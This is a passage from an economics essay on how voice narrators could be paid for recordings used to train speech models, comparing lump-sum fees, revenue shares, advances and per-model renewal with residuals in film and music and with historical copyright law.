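Here v is how much the first user values her privacy. If each person's data reveal everything about that person, and ρ is the correlation between the two users, the lowest price she would accept becomes v × (1 − ρ²) once the other user has sold their data. If v is ½, she would want ½ when the data are unrelated but would accept 0.095 when the correlation is 0.9.

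A sale at a low price can still be efficient. If both users value their privacy at less than 1, their information is worth more to the platform than to them, so selling it creates value even though the platform gets nearly all the gain. But if the second user values his privacy at 10, the first user's sale destroys far more value than it creates, and the second user can't prevent it.

The argument fits narrators much better when the loss is paid work rather than privacy, because a colleague's audiobook doesn't reveal anyone else's voiceprint. A narrator who expects a new speech model to cost her $5,000 in lost jobs might want at least $5,000 to help build it. But if the developer can build it from other people's recordings, refusing won't save those jobs, so she may accept any fee that covers an afternoon's work. If the other narrators reason the same way, together they may lose far more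 than the developer pays them, even though each made a sensible decision.

Acemoglu and colleagues find that competition between platforms doesn't solve the problem. More buyers might push up narrators' rate for an afternoon's work, but those buyers wouldn't have to pay for the lost jobs. A union has a better chance because its members can refuse together, though it would still have to compete with non-members and with LibriVox's free recordings.

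### Selling a recording more than once

A low fee may be acceptable if the narrator can sell the same recording again. In *Nonrivalry and the Economics of Data*, Jones and Tonetti (2020) argue that society may gain if data circulate widely, because many firms can use the same data at once without using them up. But a firm may hoard its data for fear that a competitor will use them to overtake it. The paper finds that giving people property rights in their own data can come close to the best outcome, because people weigh their privacy against the money they could make by selling to several firms.

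*Consumers should own their data*, a non-technical column, applies this to Tesla's driving data. If drivers owned the data, Tesla would charge more for its cars, but drivers could recover some of the cost by selling the data to other carmakers too.

For a narrator, this is mainly an argument against exclusive deals. A $500 licence to each of four developers brings in $2,000, more than a $1,200 buyout. A developer training on 10,000 voices gains little from being the only one with a particular voice, so it should ask for only a small discount if the licence is non-exclusive. Exclusivity may be worth more for a voice clone, because customers may pay extra for a voice that competitors can't use.

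The CGO's *Is data nonrivalrous?* objects that the result depends on how Jones and Tonetti define data and rivalry. *Too Much Data* raises a bigger problem for narrators, because owning a recording gives them little bargaining power if thousands of other people own something similar. Property rights let narrators sell a recording several times, but perhaps at a very low price each time.

Arrieta-Ibarra, Goff and colleagues (2018), in *Should We Treat Data as Labor?*, put more emphasis on bargaining power. They object that companies treat data as capital they created by observing people, and ignore the work of those who supplied it. They argue that paying for data as labour would encourage people to supply better data and spread the gains more evenly, and might also reduce fears of automation. They expect dominant companies, which benefit from free data, to resist, and suggest competition,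 regulation or a "data labor movement" as a counterweight.

Their argument was about things like online reviews and tagged photos, which few people think of as work. Narration is obviously work, but so is bricklaying, and bricklayers earn only a wage. The argument supports a better fee and a stronger union more directly than it supports payments for the life of a model.

### Why film and television have residuals

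Actors won residuals through contracts and strikes, without owning any copyright. Fortune (2023) explains that the system imitated music royalties, although composers and recording artists, unlike actors, had a claim to copyright. Most narrators on buyouts don't own their recordings either, but that needn't rule out a residual.

According to SAG-AFTRA, the actors' unions had won payments for television reruns by the mid-1950s. They won payments for cinema films shown on television only after the 1960 strike. A dispute over speech models could easily end the same way, with a revenue share for new recordings and a lump sum for those already in datasets.

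The argument kept returning as new technology appeared. Actors struck again in 1980 over videocassettes and pay television. WGA East's *History of WGA Contract Negotiations and Gains* describes similar disputes involving film and television writers, who moved from fixed payments for reuse on basic cable to 1.2% of the distributor's gross receipts.

In 1985 the writers went on strike over how to interpret the formula for home video. The studios applied the agreed percentage to only a fifth of video revenue, on the grounds that the rest covered the cost of making and selling cassettes. The strike collapsed after two weeks, and the writers accepted 0.3% of the distributor's gross. On $10 million of video sales, they would receive $30,000, compared with $150,000 if the percentage had applied to all the revenue. An AI company that sells a voice model together with cloud storage and customer support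 could easily make the same kind of argument.

A generous residuals formula can still lose its value when customers change their habits. The Directors Guild of America reports in *Securing the Future* that its members' home video residuals for feature films fell from $40 million in 2009 to $14 million in 2018.

Streaming weakened the link between residuals and use. Actors and writers traditionally received a payment for each television showing or DVD sale, as Fortune explains, but streaming subscribers pay for a whole catalogue, so no sale can be tied to one programme. Fordham IPLJ's *The Residual Effects of Residuals* (2023) says that streaming residuals depended on a service's number of subscribers rather than how many people watched a programme, and asks whether they had become "a flat fee for endless reuse". The deal that ended the 2023 actors' strike added a bonus for the most-watched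 programmes.

A foundation voice model resembles a streaming catalogue, since customers pay for the whole model and not for one narrator's recordings.

### Who gets the money in music

Royalties in recorded music go mostly to a few successful artists. Labels usually pay an advance and then keep the artist's royalties until they have recovered it. According to the UK government study, if the industry's own success ratios are accurate, only about one recording in ten earns back its advance. The artists on the other nine have royalty contracts but receive much the same as they would have from a single fee.

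Some labels have since agreed to stop counting old debts. The British label group Beggars writes off any remaining debt 15 years after it stops working actively with an artist. It told the UK study that this cancels nearly £1 million of debt a year but leads to only about £75,000 a year in extra royalties, including the effect of a minimum royalty rate. Much of the debt was on records that hardly sold. Complete Music Update (2025) reported in July that UK labels had made a package of commitments, including royalties for older artists who had never recovered their advances and higher minimum fees for session musicians.

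The EU's 20% fund for old recordings gives some idea of how later payments work for session musicians, who are in a similar position to narrators in a dataset. The European Commission's *Report on the application of Directive 2011/77/EU* (2025) found that collections were growing slowly but steadily in seven countries. Collecting societies and performers' associations still thought the fund had made little difference to musicians' incomes, partly because it had mostly covered recordings from the 1960s so far. In Britain, the fund had paid out about £600,000 by mid-2018, according to the UK government's *Copyright term extension for sound recordings* (2018).

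The fund also ran into practical problems. In Slovenia, a collecting society must show that the benefits of managing a right justify the costs, and the society concerned thought the payments would be too small. Poland's state record company had made many of the old recordings but no longer exists. Another label now sells them, but Polish law requires the original producer to pay, so the new label owes nothing. Several countries struggled to identify who had played on old records.

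AI companies could have all these problems within a few years, especially if one company buys another's model without taking on the seller's debts to contributors. Good records and a clause that binds later owners, like Ethovox's, would prevent some of the problems.

Small payments can still be practical over a long period. The London publisher Longman recorded half-profits for the novelist Amelia Opie by hand in its early nineteenth-century ledgers. In 1840 it paid her £2.41 for a novel it had published in 1812. *Copyright and the Profitability of Authorship* (MacGarvie and Moser, 2015) collects these records along with payments for about 200 other works of fiction.

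Opie also sold one book outright, *Simple Tales*, whose copyright Longman bought for £400 in 1806. Her half of the profits from *Tales of Real Life*, published in 1813, came to about £413 over two decades, with about two-thirds of it paid by January 1814. Comparing two different books can't show which arrangement was better, but a share that pays out mostly in its first year isn't much riskier than a fee. A speech model's revenue would probably take longer to build up.

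### Whether later claims reduce the first payment

If a law gives contributors a claim on later earnings, buyers may pay less at the start, but there is very little evidence of how much less. Britain's competition regulator warned in 2022 that helping established musicians renegotiate could mean lower advances for new ones, because it had found no large excess profits to pay for both. But the UK government study found no empirical evidence of how such rights had affected contract terms in any country. The effect is hard to measure because contracts are private and companies change their advances for many other reasons.

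The theory is clearer. In 2016 Germany gave authors who had sold exclusive rights for a lump sum the option of licensing a second publisher after ten years. The original publisher can go on selling the work but loses its exclusivity. Karas and Kirstein (2017), in *More Rights, Less Income?*, modelled how a publisher would respond. If neither side has a better alternative, the first fee before the reform is:

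Fee = α × (early profit + discounted expected later profit − investment)

α is the author's bargaining power, from 0 to 1. Suppose α is 0.3 and the publisher expects profits worth €30,000 in today's money after its investment. The author gets €9,000. If competition from a second publisher would reduce those profits to €22,000, the fee falls to €6,600. The author then needs to get more than €2,400 from the second publisher, again in today's money, to come out ahead.

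The second publisher in the model only wants successful works, so the first bears the cost of the failures but shares the market for the successes. The first publisher therefore also spends less on promotion. In the published version, Karas and Kirstein (2019) find that authors do benefit if the new publisher revives a work the first had stopped selling. That exception won't help many narrators, since a company that is still selling a speech model hasn't abandoned their recordings.

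A British law from 1814 offers some indirect evidence. Before then, copyright in a new book lasted 14 years, plus another 14 if the author was still alive. The new law extended it to 28 years or the author's lifetime, whichever was longer, and ended the author's right of renewal. Publishers were therefore buying more years of sales, with less risk of losing the rights partway through.

MacGarvie and Moser found that the median inflation-adjusted payment to an author rose from about £84 before the change to £166 afterwards. Excluding Walter Scott, whose novels earned exceptional sums, it rose from £83 to about £132. Lump sums rose most, from a median of £111 to £305, also excluding Scott.

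The theory would predict this, since a publisher that gets more should pay more. But the comparison has no control group, the market for novels was changing anyway, and the law that removed the renewal also made copyright longer. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much of the increase, if any, came from ending the authors' later claim.

American law lets authors terminate a copyright transfer after 35 years. This right probably has little effect on advances, because at a 10% discount rate, a dollar due in 35 years is worth less than four cents today. In *How Big is Copyright's Second Bite?*, Buccafusco et al. (2026) assembled more than 150,000 terminations from 1978 to 2021 and found that authors had terminated only a small percentage of eligible transfers, and that most of the terminations made already successful authors richer.

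An earlier American law gave authors a second term of copyright, but publishers often made them sign away both terms at the start. *US Termination Rights* (Yuvaraj and Giblin, 2025) describes how rights holders' behaviour has often made these provisions ineffective. Authors can't waive the present termination right in advance, and a similar right for narrators would need the same protection.

A revenue share that starts in a model's first year would affect fees much more than a right that starts in year 35. Laws that apply only to old contracts can't reduce a fee that someone has already received, though companies might recover the cost from the next group of contributors.

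### Combining a fee with later payments

Contributors can receive both a fee and a share. For 13 of the 207 works in *Copyright and the Profitability of Authorship*, the payment combined a lump sum with a share of the profits. Ethovox's agreement also pays both a session fee and a revenue share. The table compares five versions of the $1,200 offer, using the original assumptions and present values.

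| Offer | If the model fails | If it succeeds | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,200 fee | $1,200 | $1,200 | $1,200 |
| Full share, no fee | $0 | $15,163 | $1,516 |
| $600 fee and half the share | $600 | $8,182 | $1,358 |
| $1,200 fee, then half the share from year three | $1,200 | $5,310 | $1,611 |
| $1,200 advance on the full share | $1,200 | $15,272 | $2,607 |

With the advance, the developer deducts $1,200 from the first year's payment, as a record label would. This is the best deal for the narrator and costs the developer the most, so a real developer would offer a smaller percentage or a smaller advance.

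A half-and-half deal suits a narrator who can take some financial risk. It also makes the narrator's pay depend less on guessing the model's prospects correctly when the fee is set. If the true chance of success is 30%, a narrator with only a fee still gets $1,200, while the average value of the half-and-half deal rises to $2,874.

Under the offer with payments from year three, the narrator keeps the $1,200 whatever happens and receives a share only after the model has had two successful years. A contract could instead start the share at a revenue threshold, such as $10 million in total sales. Either condition avoids administering small payments for models that never sell, which would be most models under these assumptions. But the share adds $411 to the developer's average cost. If the developer won't spend more than $1,200 on average, it will cut the fee to about $789, and nine times in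 ten the narrator will be $411 worse off.

German and EU law lets some performers ask for more money after an unexpected success. But the UK government study found that people rarely use such rights, partly because claims are expensive and creators fear that companies will blacklist them. A threshold in the contract means nobody has to prove the original fee was unfair. The developer could still try to stay below it by selling the model through a subsidiary, or by giving it away with another product and charging more for that product. A threshold based on minutes of generated speech would be harder to avoid, provided the contributors can check the figures.

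Renewal for each model generation is the most flexible of these designs. The developer pays for one model, keeps the right to sell it, and negotiates again before using the recording or the old parameters to build the next one. By then both sides know how well the first model sold. Musicians in the UK study wanted a mandatory review of their contracts after five or ten years, but a speech model may have several successors in that time.

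This also avoids some of the damage in the German publishing model, because a developer that keeps its finished product has less reason to cut investment than one that might lose it. Renewal also matters for reasons other than money. Dagan and Van Houweling (2025), in *Reconstructing Copyright Reversion*, note that people usually defend an author's right to reclaim a work as a second chance at payment, but their title describes it as releasing authors from "their own dead hands". Renewal would likewise give narrators a second chance to refuse, however good the first fee was.

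A contributor who is paid for each model takes on a new risk, that there will be no next model. At a 10% discount rate, $339 for each of five models, released two years apart, is worth the same as $1,200 now. If the developer closes after the second model, the narrator's payments are worth only about $619 now.

The other weakness is unequal bargaining power. An actor with a popular clone could ask for much more at the first renewal, but leaving out one narrator among 10,000 would have almost no effect on the next model. If that narrator renegotiates alone, the new fee may be lower than the first. A collective agreement could set the renewal price in advance, for instance by raising the original fee in line with the previous model's revenue, and leave each contributor free to refuse.
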